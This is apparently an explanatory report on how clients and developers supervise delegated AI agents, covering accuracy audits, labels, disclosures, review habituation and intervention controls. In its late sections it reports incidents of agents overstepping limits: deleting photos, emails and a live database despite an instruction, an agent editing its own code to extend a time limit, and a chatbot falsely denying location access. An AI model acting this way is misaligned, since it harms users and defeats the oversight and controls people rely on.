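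The figure is also an estimate, and it is less precise when the auditor tests fewer bookings. If the auditor tested 2,000 bookings, a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true accuracy runs from about 97.3% to 98.5%, and the company should expect between 7 and 14 errors. If the auditor tested only 100, the interval runs from about 93.0% to 99.4%, and the company should expect between 3 and 35 errors.

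The mix of tasks in the sample can matter even more. Suppose 90% of the test bookings were simple domestic flights, which the agent got right 99.5% of the time, and 10% were trips with several airlines, which it got right 84.5% of the time. The average is still 98%, but a company that books only trips with several airlines should expect about 78 errors in 500 bookings.

The published figure could also lead this company to stop checking. If a $5 check catches 40% of errors and saves $200 for each one it catches, it isn't worth doing at the published error rate of 2%. At the company's real error rate of 15.5%, the same check saves an average of $12.40 per booking, so the company should check every booking. Separate figures for each type of trip would have prevented the mistake.

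An audit also goes out of date. A provider can replace the language model behind a service overnight without changing the service's name or appearance, and the new model may be worse at something the client depends on. In two of OpenAI's tests, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than an earlier model at mentioning obstacles. If an update lowered the booking agent's accuracy from 98% to 95%, the company would get about 25 errors instead of 10, and the website might still show 98%. The agent's instructions, its tools and the airline sites it uses can also change.

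WIK's *Trust in data processing*, a study of data security seals in Germany, describes certificates as evidence only that a company met the audit criteria on a specific date. It found 49 seals and certificates that might be relevant to small and medium-sized businesses, and concluded that these businesses often can't tell whether a seal or certificate meets their requirements without doing their own research.

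### Stated accuracy and experience

People respond to a system's stated accuracy even when nothing else about the system differs. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people read about 40 speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers told some participants that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and gave others no figure. After 20 dates, everyone learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

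All the groups saw the same predictions. Before the feedback, people who had read a figure of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than people who had read 60%, 70% or nothing. The stated figure accounted for about 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. After the feedback it accounted for 1.4%, so experience weakened the effect but did not remove it. A ten-cent bonus for each right answer made no detectable difference.

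The accuracy figures were real. The researchers had built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on a separate set of 500 people but made the same predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment. Participants therefore received the same advice whether they had the "60%" model or the "95%" model. The case is contrived, but a client's own tasks can differ from an auditor's sample in the same way.

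Two further experiments varied the model's accuracy in the first half. In one, with 757 people, the stated accuracy (60% or 90%) still affected reliance after participants learned that the model had been right every time, but had no significant effect after they learned that it had been right only 55% of the time. In the other, with 1,042 people and a stated accuracy of 50% or 90%, both stated and observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model afterwards.

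These participants could adjust their trust because the researchers scored the model for them. Clients of a delegated service have to track its accuracy themselves, and they count silent errors as successes. If 10 of the company's 500 bookings are wrong and it notices only four, the agent seems right 99.2% of the time, which is higher than the auditor's figure.

### Choosing between services

A stated accuracy may be most useful before the client delegates anything. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which some AI systems were poor. In each of ten rounds, participants working on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten systems. A system's quality consisted of an accuracy score and a data quality score, which represented how well it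 would cope with new cases. Some participants saw neither score, others saw only the accuracy score, and one further group saw both in a market with many poor systems.

Without scores, people delegated too little when poor systems were rare and too much when such systems were common. Showing the accuracy score did not change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. This improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though it shrank when poor systems dominated the market. People who saw both scores avoided the poor systems, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating every decision.

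Explaining a single recommendation tends to make people more likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. The accuracy score improved results by changing which system people relied on, without changing how much they relied on systems overall. This depends on scores being true and comparable across the whole market. Erlei and colleagues point out that providers generally have an incentive to publish favourable information and hide the rest.

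Telling people how good a system is may also affect them differently from telling them how it works. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Task Delegation from AI to Humans*, compared the two in an experiment where an AI handed image tasks to people. Participants who read about the AI's advantages completed more tasks, while those who read about how it worked were more accurate. Trust in the AI helped explain how many tasks they completed but not their accuracy. The participants were doing the work rather than commissioning it, so the result is only suggestive for clients, but it fits the pattern in which praise for a system encourages use without improving judgement.

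Some people may also adjust their beliefs about an AI to feel comfortable delegating to it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) asked 5,639 people to make a decision about a charitable donation or delegate it to an AI or another person. When the donation was real, participants adjusted their beliefs about the AI's capability in ways that could justify delegating. Hüholt suggests that this is easier when a system is opaque. A published error rate would make it harder, if people looked at the rate.

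### Certification labels

A certification label summarizes an audit's result in a symbol. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation developed for digital services. In a survey, 302 Swiss residents each picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. Participants rated both from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated both again, assuming the systems had received it.

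| | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

The audit behind this label covers 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The reliability criteria include keeping the service running, which is different from making correct diagnoses. In separate interviews with 12 people, some noticed that the label gave no measure of accuracy and warned that it could lead to "blind trust". The label therefore increased people's trust in a diagnostic system even though the audit may not have tested its diagnoses.

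Interviewees also misunderstood some of what the label covered. Eleven of the twelve had the right idea of the security criteria, but only two had expected the actual meaning of "fair user interaction". The label is valid for three years, with two audits in that time, but a provider may change its model far more often.

Everyone in the survey rated the systems before and after reading about the label, and there was no comparison group. Some may have raised their ratings because the researchers had drawn attention to the label. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. Their main example was MyJob, a fictional AI system that screens job applications.

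In the first experiment, with 128 people, a simple label raised participants' belief in MyJob's competence by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, the simple label raised it by 2.1 points, and a label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI, but no test results, raised it by 2.6. In the third, with 846 people, mostly in the UK, the label raised trust by similar amounts whether the stakes were high or low. Scharowski and colleagues had found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

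The third experiment also showed that people trusted an unlabelled system less after seeing a labelled one. The unlabelled system carried a notice that it had not received a label, and participants learned nothing else about its quality. A provider that has never applied for certification could therefore lose trust even if its service is as reliable as a certified one.

The systems in both sets of studies were hypothetical, so they had no actual quality that people's trust could exceed or fall short of. The studies show that labels can raise trust, but testing whether labels help people match their trust to a system's quality would require systems that really differ in quality. Researchers could let people delegate tasks to good and bad systems, label some of each, and compare how many wrong results people accept from labeled and unlabeled systems.

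Labels don't always persuade people. *In seal we trust?* (2024), an online experiment by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, found that seals generally did not change trust in AI systems, though trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Why So Skeptical?*, an experiment with 757 people on website seals, found that a seal can backfire with sceptical consumers, who mistrusted the provider more and felt less protected. People also disagree about who should do the certifying. Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees wanted an independent body, but those in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) were divided between outside certification and certification by the provider.

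A certificate may also make later failures more damaging to the provider. OwnYourAI, a vendor, summarised an experiment on certified AI. It reports that an unreliable system violated people's expectations more if it had a certificate, so their trust fell further. This loss of trust helps the client only if the failures are visible.

### Statements that AI did the work

A provider can also simply disclose that it used AI. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, published by Prajod, Cools and colleagues in January 2026, examined how readers respond when a news outlet does this. Forty people read short articles on politics and lifestyle, all either lightly edited or largely written by AI. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then read eight with a one-line disclosure, and the other read eight with a paragraph that described what the AI had done, confirmed that a human had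 reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

Participants could spend a token to see an article's source, and they believed tokens were limited. At the end of each session, they decided whether to subscribe to the outlet.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in articles (3 to 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
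| Sources checked per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Only the detailed statement lowered trust, and the drop was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles. People checked sources more often with either statement than with none. The evidence that a one-line statement prompts checking without lowering trust is weak. The session without disclosure always came first, so people may have used more tokens later because the session was ending or they wanted to try the feature. In interviews, 22 participants said they had checked a source because the topic interested them, while 19 mentioned trust. A token also showed only the headline and logo of the original article, which is not enough to verify anything.

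The researchers analysed data from 34 of the 40 participants. The other six said they had not noticed or read the statement in at least one session, although the instructions had told them to read it. Readers without such instructions would presumably miss it more often. Although the detailed version lowered trust, 22 of the 34 preferred it because it seemed more transparent.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports a more consistent loss of trust. In thirteen experiments, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust in professors, analysts and managers, and in organisations such as investment funds. Trust fell regardless of how the disclosure was worded or whether it was compulsory. It fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI, so keeping quiet is risky for anyone who might be found out.

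Schilke and Reimann measured trust in a person or organisation that had used AI for its work, while the news experiment measured whether articles seemed fair, accurate and unbiased. With fewer than 20 people per group, the news experiment could also have missed a small loss of trust caused by the one-line statement. Both results are more relevant to the client of an accountant or travel agency that passes the work to an AI agent. Neither applies directly to Maya, who knows that an AI agent books her flights.

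A fall in trust is not necessarily a bad outcome, either. Every article in the news experiment involved AI, but readers who saw no disclosure statement were not told this, so their higher ratings may have been less accurate.

### Disclosed conflicts of interest

An audit or label can leave out who pays the provider. Suppose Maya's agent earns a commission from some airlines and displays a notice saying so. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people can allow for a disclosed bias. Participants estimated the value of coins in jars seen briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who could look more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. Some participants with the second kind of adviser learned how the adviser was paid.

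The estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little. Advisers exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. If disclosure leads an adviser to add another $4 to an inflated estimate, and the client responds by subtracting another $2, the client ends up $2 further from the truth than without the disclosure.

Disclosure may not make an AI agent exaggerate as the advisers did, because software has no guilt for a warning to relieve, although the people who set its rankings could behave like the advisers. The client's difficulty remains, because a notice about commissions shows the direction of the bias but not its size. The people whom Li and colleagues warned about an overconfident AI had a similar difficulty, and discounted its right answers too. Seeing the price of the best flight that pays no commission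 would help Maya more, because it would show her what the conflict might be costing her.

### The investment-loss notice

Managed investment is an older kind of delegation, in which the manager buys and sells without asking the client each time. In 2018 the EU began requiring portfolio managers to tell a client by the end of the business day when the portfolio had lost 10% of its value since the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10%. On a portfolio worth €100,000, the first notice comes at €90,000 and the second at €80,000. Under a 2021 amendment, managers have to send these notices to professional clients only if the clients ask for them.

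Unlike an audit, the notice concerns the client's own money and arrives while the client can still withdraw what is left. The manager also can't avoid sending it by writing a reassuring summary, because a numerical threshold triggers it. But the threshold measures losses, which don't always reflect the manager's mistakes. A sound portfolio can fall 10% in a bad month for the whole market, and a manager who earns 2% while the market gains 20% doesn't have to send a notice.

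Clients may also react badly to the news. In *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (1997), Gneezy and Potters let people bet on a lottery that made money on average. Those who saw the result and chose a new bet every round bet less than those who did so every three rounds. Seeing losses more often seems to have discouraged them from making a good bet. During the market fall of March 2020, the UK's financial regulator let managers who had already sent a client one notice send general updates instead of further notices. Neither the experiment nor the regulator's decision shows whether the notice helps clients on balance. To find out, researchers would need to compare what similar clients do with and without it, and check whether those who sell had good reason to.

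### Reports for expert examiners

Most of these reports ask the client to interpret something that an expert would find easier. Another option is to write logs and audits for examiners and let clients benefit indirectly. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues discuss three measures that would help governments, companies and others oversee agents:

- Agent identifiers would show that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and could carry further information about it.
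- Real-time monitoring would flag problematic behaviour while the agent is working.
- Activity logs would record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators could examine them after an incident.

One argument for this approach is that an examiner can see patterns that no single client can. Suppose an agent misreads a certain baggage rule in one booking out of 500. A client who makes 500 bookings would see about one such error and may put it down to bad luck. An examiner with the logs of 100,000 bookings could find about 200 errors with the same cause. The clients also share the cost of the search, so it can be worth the money for all of them together even if it would never be for Maya alone.

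The same logs contain many details of clients' lives and businesses. Chan and colleagues discuss the privacy risks of such measures and the power they could concentrate in whoever holds the information. Choosing between outside and internal auditors also involves a trade-off. Scharowski and colleagues note that outside auditors may lack access to a company's internal processes, which are often trade secrets, while companies typically don't publish internal audit results, so it is often unclear whether they acted on them.

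Clients would still need to be told some of the examiners' findings. An examiner who traces a fault to one version of an agent could have the provider search its logs for every booking it affected and notify those clients. Maya would then learn that her ticket was wrong, which she couldn't have learned from the agent's average accuracy. She could act on the notice if it reached her before the flight.

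## How supervision changes over repeated use

Maya may read her agent's first ten booking summaries line by line and barely glance at the fiftieth. If the agent has proved reliable, she is right to check less, because closer checking would take more effort than it is worth. But if the provider then switches to a model that mishandles baggage rules and she still doesn't check, her reduced checking is no longer justified.

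Maya taps "approve" in both cases, so a researcher can tell them apart only by finding out how often the work she accepts is wrong.

### Why a good record can mislead

A run of good results is weak evidence that an agent is reliable when its errors can go unnoticed. Suppose one booking in ten is wrong. If Maya noticed every error, she would have only a 12% chance of seeing 20 bookings in a row that look right (0.9²⁰). If she notices 40% of errors, only 4% of bookings look wrong to her, and the chance rises to 44% (0.96²⁰). If she notices 10% of errors, the chance is 82%. The less she checks, the better the agent's record looks to her, because she notices fewer errors.

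In *Ironies of automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails, but deprives them of the practice they need to do so. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran a flight simulation in which an automated system did the monitoring. Participants noticed fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but only if they had other tasks to do. The researchers called this complacency. Clients of a delegated service are usually in the same position, since they delegate work so they can do something else.

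### Checking work that seems finished

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check an agent's work when nothing appears to be wrong. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, silently wrong on another and visibly wrong on the third.

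Automatic checks passed the correct code and the silently wrong code, but failed the visibly wrong code with a comment describing the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could hand in their work only after it passed the checks, but the instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In one task, the agent had to calculate a member's balance from charges and refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

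The researchers had results for 71 tasks with silent errors, and participants left the error unresolved in 43 of them. In 34 of those 43 (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error. Most participants had also done some checking, as the researchers found by tracing how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks with silent errors (of 71) |
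|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required pass | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed the error | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways, for a total of 28. Errors most often went unfixed because the checks were too general, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five tasks, the participant had output that revealed the error but did not see what it meant.

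The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they caught the silent error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Counting clicks and keystrokes would therefore be a poor way to measure how well someone supervises an agent.

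One participant recalled accepting the solution: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The pass was accurate but covered only the basic functions, and the participant took it to mean that the whole task had succeeded. A work summary that truthfully reports that the tests passed can mislead a client in the same way if the client does not ask what they tested.

Passing the checks was some evidence that the code was correct. Two thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong, but only half of those that passed the checks were wrong. In ordinary work, a good agent would be wrong far less often, so accepting code that passes might be sensible, and participants may have brought that habit to the study. One participant also mentioned putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

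### After a visible failure

An obvious mistake might make people check more carefully afterwards. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person recalled that discovering an AI had cited a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

Overall, the experiment found no such effect. Participants caught 38.9% of silent errors that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. The researchers then divided the later errors by timing. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 errors (50%) that came directly after the visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 (9.1%) that came after a correct task in between.

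The researchers suggest that the failure briefly restored people's vigilance and that one success undid it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and one more success would have doubled the success rate on those tasks to 18%. The published counts are also inconsistent, since the 40% corresponds to 14 successes but the two groups total 13.

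Task order may also have contributed. The silent errors varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, and different tasks appeared in different positions. The difference remained after adjusting for each task's average difficulty. But when a correct task came in between, the silent error was always in the last task of the round, so tiredness could have played a part. Fading vigilance also can't easily explain a rate as low as 9.1%. If the warning had worn off, the rate would probably have returned to roughly the 39% seen before a visible failure.

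Participants improved more clearly between rounds. After the first round, they learned which of their three solutions had failed, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Practice could explain some of this improvement, because every participant received the feedback and there was no group without it for comparison. Still, participants learned from the feedback that their own checking had missed mistakes, whereas a visible failure would have shown them only that the agent makes mistakes.

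### Reviews of agents' code over seven months

A laboratory session is too short to show how supervision changes over months. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on public software projects. The reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews in total over seven months.

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
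|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

When the researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Although 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

Some simple explanations don't fit. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests did not get noticeably smaller. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the date did, although the two are hard to separate because they increase together.

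Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people approve by reflex after many good experiences. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely. This doesn't follow, because someone with good reason to expect fewer errors also has good reason to look for them less, and better code leaves less to comment on. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and that the agents received updates during the period.

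The median wait before a review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The researchers attribute this to longer queues, not slower reading, but their data do not show how long anyone spent on the code. The study is good evidence that reviewers approved more and commented less. To find out whether reviewers had become too lenient, researchers could ask independent experts to inspect samples of approved code from the early and late months and compare the number of defects.

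### Approval fatigue and shortcuts

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call it "approval fatigue" when an agent asks for permission so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT*, including a developer who said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

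A high approval rate does not prove fatigue. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a person who read every one carefully would approve just as many. To test for fatigue, researchers would have to insert some harmful requests and see whether people who had already approved hundreds of requests were more likely to approve the harmful ones.

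People may also check less at one stage because they plan to check at another. Six of the ten people whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed the plans that agents write before starting work, limited the time they spent on them or let the agent proceed. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the finished code line by line. Another skipped part of a plan, and reading it would have saved 30 minutes later.

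Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found a similar range of habits in interviews with 17 developers who used agents at work. The developers supervised agents in at least four ways:

- setting limits and preferences before giving the agent a task
- working on the plan with the agent
- watching the agent while it worked
- reviewing the finished result.

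Felder and colleagues report that these developers rarely watched the agent in real time. Some put less effort into reviewing the code because they assumed the agent would follow its plan. But *From Plan to Action* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Felder and colleagues cite, found that agents often depart from their plans. Developers who rely on this assumption can therefore miss a change they would have rejected. Developers also treated test results as guarantees of correct code, much as participants in the programming experiment relied on a pass.

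Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect supervision. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and all had experience with agents. The interviews therefore show which shortcuts some heavy users take, but not how common those shortcuts are or how many errors get through.

### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

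Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents for a long time become less able to do it well. This is a stronger claim than that people get tired of checking, and it applies Bainbridge's irony to AI. Some steps in the argument have much more direct evidence than others.

1. *People stop examining what they approve.* Agents ask for many approvals and produce more material than anyone can review. Developers describe this happening to them, and the fall in comments on agents' code is consistent with it. Neither kind of evidence measures attention directly.
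2. *Their skills decline because they do less of the work.* Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss and reduced critical thinking among users of AI and other automation. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people were not supervising agents. One of the people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty", which is direct testimony but not a measurement.
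3. *With weaker skills, they miss more errors.* In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. This supports the view that skill matters. It doesn't show that anyone had lost skill by using agents, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.
4. *Poor supervision makes later agents worse.* Developers often train models on human feedback. If people approve work without examining it, training could reinforce the mistakes they let through. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop, and none of the studies of supervision described here tested it.

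The full argument needs evidence from the same people over time. Researchers could assign some developers to supervise agents for six months and others to keep doing part of the work by hand, testing both groups before and after on agent-written code with known errors. If only the first group found fewer errors in the second test, that would be strong evidence of lost ability. If a large reward restored that group's performance, the problem would be effort rather than skill.

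Such a study would also need to measure how much people defer to agents at the start, which can be a lot. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts used a coding agent to estimate the effect of a farm programme and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysis involved four decisions, such as which statistical method to use, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge.

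Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers had instructed the agent to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

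Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error. The analysts may have found its arguments persuasive, or accepted them to save effort. The trial lasted a single session of about an hour, so it can't show that repeated use makes people more deferential. It does show that people can defer to an agent at a high rate without first seeing months of good results. If a researcher found the same 86% among people who had used agents for a year, the researcher couldn't conclude that the year of use had caused it.

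### Whether experienced users supervise in a different way

The main reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that experienced users still supervise the agent, but they let it work and intervene when needed instead of approving every step. The largest body of evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code.

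By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

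Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent proceed and stop it if something goes wrong. On this view, effective supervision means being able to intervene when it matters. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same data, emphasising that experienced users grant agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

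Automatic approval could partly explain the rise in interruptions. Someone who approves each step can correct the agent whenever it asks for permission. With automatic approval, they have to interrupt the agent to correct it midway. Interruptions could therefore increase even if the total number of corrections stays the same or falls.

Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. In a sample that Anthropic classified using Claude, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

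People interrupt an agent when they notice a problem, so someone who is good at stopping one that has visibly gone wrong may still accept a finished result that looks right but isn't. Asking people to approve each step doesn't fully solve this, because it becomes less practical as tasks get longer. On Anthropic's platform for developers, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones.

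The company's internal figures look more like a justified saving of effort. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the average doesn't show whether staff intervened less on the right tasks, and any silent errors counted as successes would make the agent's improvement seem larger than it was.

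Skilled users can also have good reasons to delegate more. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using Claude to rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. Claude Code took about 12 actions for each instruction from an expert, compared with five for a novice. There was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher.

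These ratings depend partly on whether the user corrected the agent, so steering a session well could itself make a user seem more expert. A silent error can also pass the tests that count as evidence of success. The figures are therefore better evidence that knowledgeable people get more done with agents than that they catch more of the agents' mistakes.

A smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), suggests that experts sometimes complete less of a task to protect quality. It examined 20 professionals who used the same agent for the same data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted completing less so that they could break the problem into parts and check the agent's output carefully.

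Being used to agents is different from knowing the subject they work on. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, better Python programmers fixed more silent errors, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. Likewise, Maya could become very good at telling when her booking agent is stuck without learning anything about baggage rules.

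## Whether previews, approvals and overrides give the client control

Knowing that the new flight lands after the ceremony helps Maya only if she can still refuse or cancel it. Products offer several ways to act on such information. A preview shows an action before the agent takes it. An approval step makes the agent wait until the client agrees. A stop command halts the agent partway through an action, and an override changes or reverses something it has already done. A preview without an approval step is only a notice, because the agent goes ahead whether or not anyone has read it.

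### What an effective intervention needs

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people need four things to supervise an agent. They need to know what it can do and how it tends to fail. They also need to see its actions, including its assumptions and intermediate steps, since being able to pause an agent is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it has been doing. Finally, they need a way to direct it, such as limiting the files it can open, and the ability to step in while this can still make a difference.

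Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly reported incidents in which something went wrong between people and a deployed AI system. Some of them show what happens when one of the four is missing:

- Knowledge: Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's.
- Sight: a user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.
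- Means: an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source program, began deleting a woman's emails in bulk. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect.
- Time: a Cursor coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in roughly nine seconds.

The woman whose emails disappeared was a director of AI alignment at Meta. She understood the problem, saw it happening and reacted at once. A better report would not have helped her, because she had to reach her computer to end the program, and by then more than 200 emails were gone. These cases come from news reports and incident databases, so they show how supervision can fail but not how often it does.

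Passi and Singh observe that agent products mostly emphasise ways to intervene and give less attention to what users know and can see. They think this is partly because adding a confirmation button is easier than designing a usable account of the agent's work. In one system they describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour to read the messages, probably longer than it would take to look up the answer.

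### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

To see what supervision involves in practice, Passi and Singh spent time with a computational biology team that tests agents on ordinary laboratory work. The team has experience checking an agent's work afterwards, checking it along the way and giving it instructions beforehand.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The agent should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent seemed to have passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how it had reached the answer. Auditing afterwards was soon enough here because they could reject the result, but it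 would have been too late for a client who had already acted on it.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher checked the work by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines do not alternate, something earlier in the analysis is wrong. The check takes seconds, but it misses some errors. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one frame, and the plot would still look normal. Passi and Singh use this as an example of monitoring, but the team did not watch its agents continuously, and nobody in the example stopped one midway.

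The team also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent's ability. Clients face a similar trade-off for a different reason, since spelling out every detail uses up the time that delegation was supposed to save. Maya could have prevented the late flight if she had thought to type "arrive by 1 pm".

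An instruction also differs from a limit that the agent cannot cross. Wang and colleagues describe a company founder who told Replit's coding agent to change nothing, but it deleted his live database anyway. Passi and Singh recount that the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, tried during tests to edit its code to extend the time limit on its experiments. If Maya tells her agent to spend no more than $400, she relies on it to obey, but if she gives it a payment card with a $400 limit, the bank will refuse a larger payment whatever the agent does.

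### Items in a cart and emails that have gone

A shopper can remove a wrong item from an online cart before paying, so a report that arrives after an agent has added the item is nearly as useful as a preview. If the agent has already sent an email, a report can't stop it, but the client can still use the report to send a correction, apologise or seek compensation from the provider.

Sometimes redress is impossible too. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring what it could do in a booking system. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place. That person had never used the agent and had no way to supervise it.

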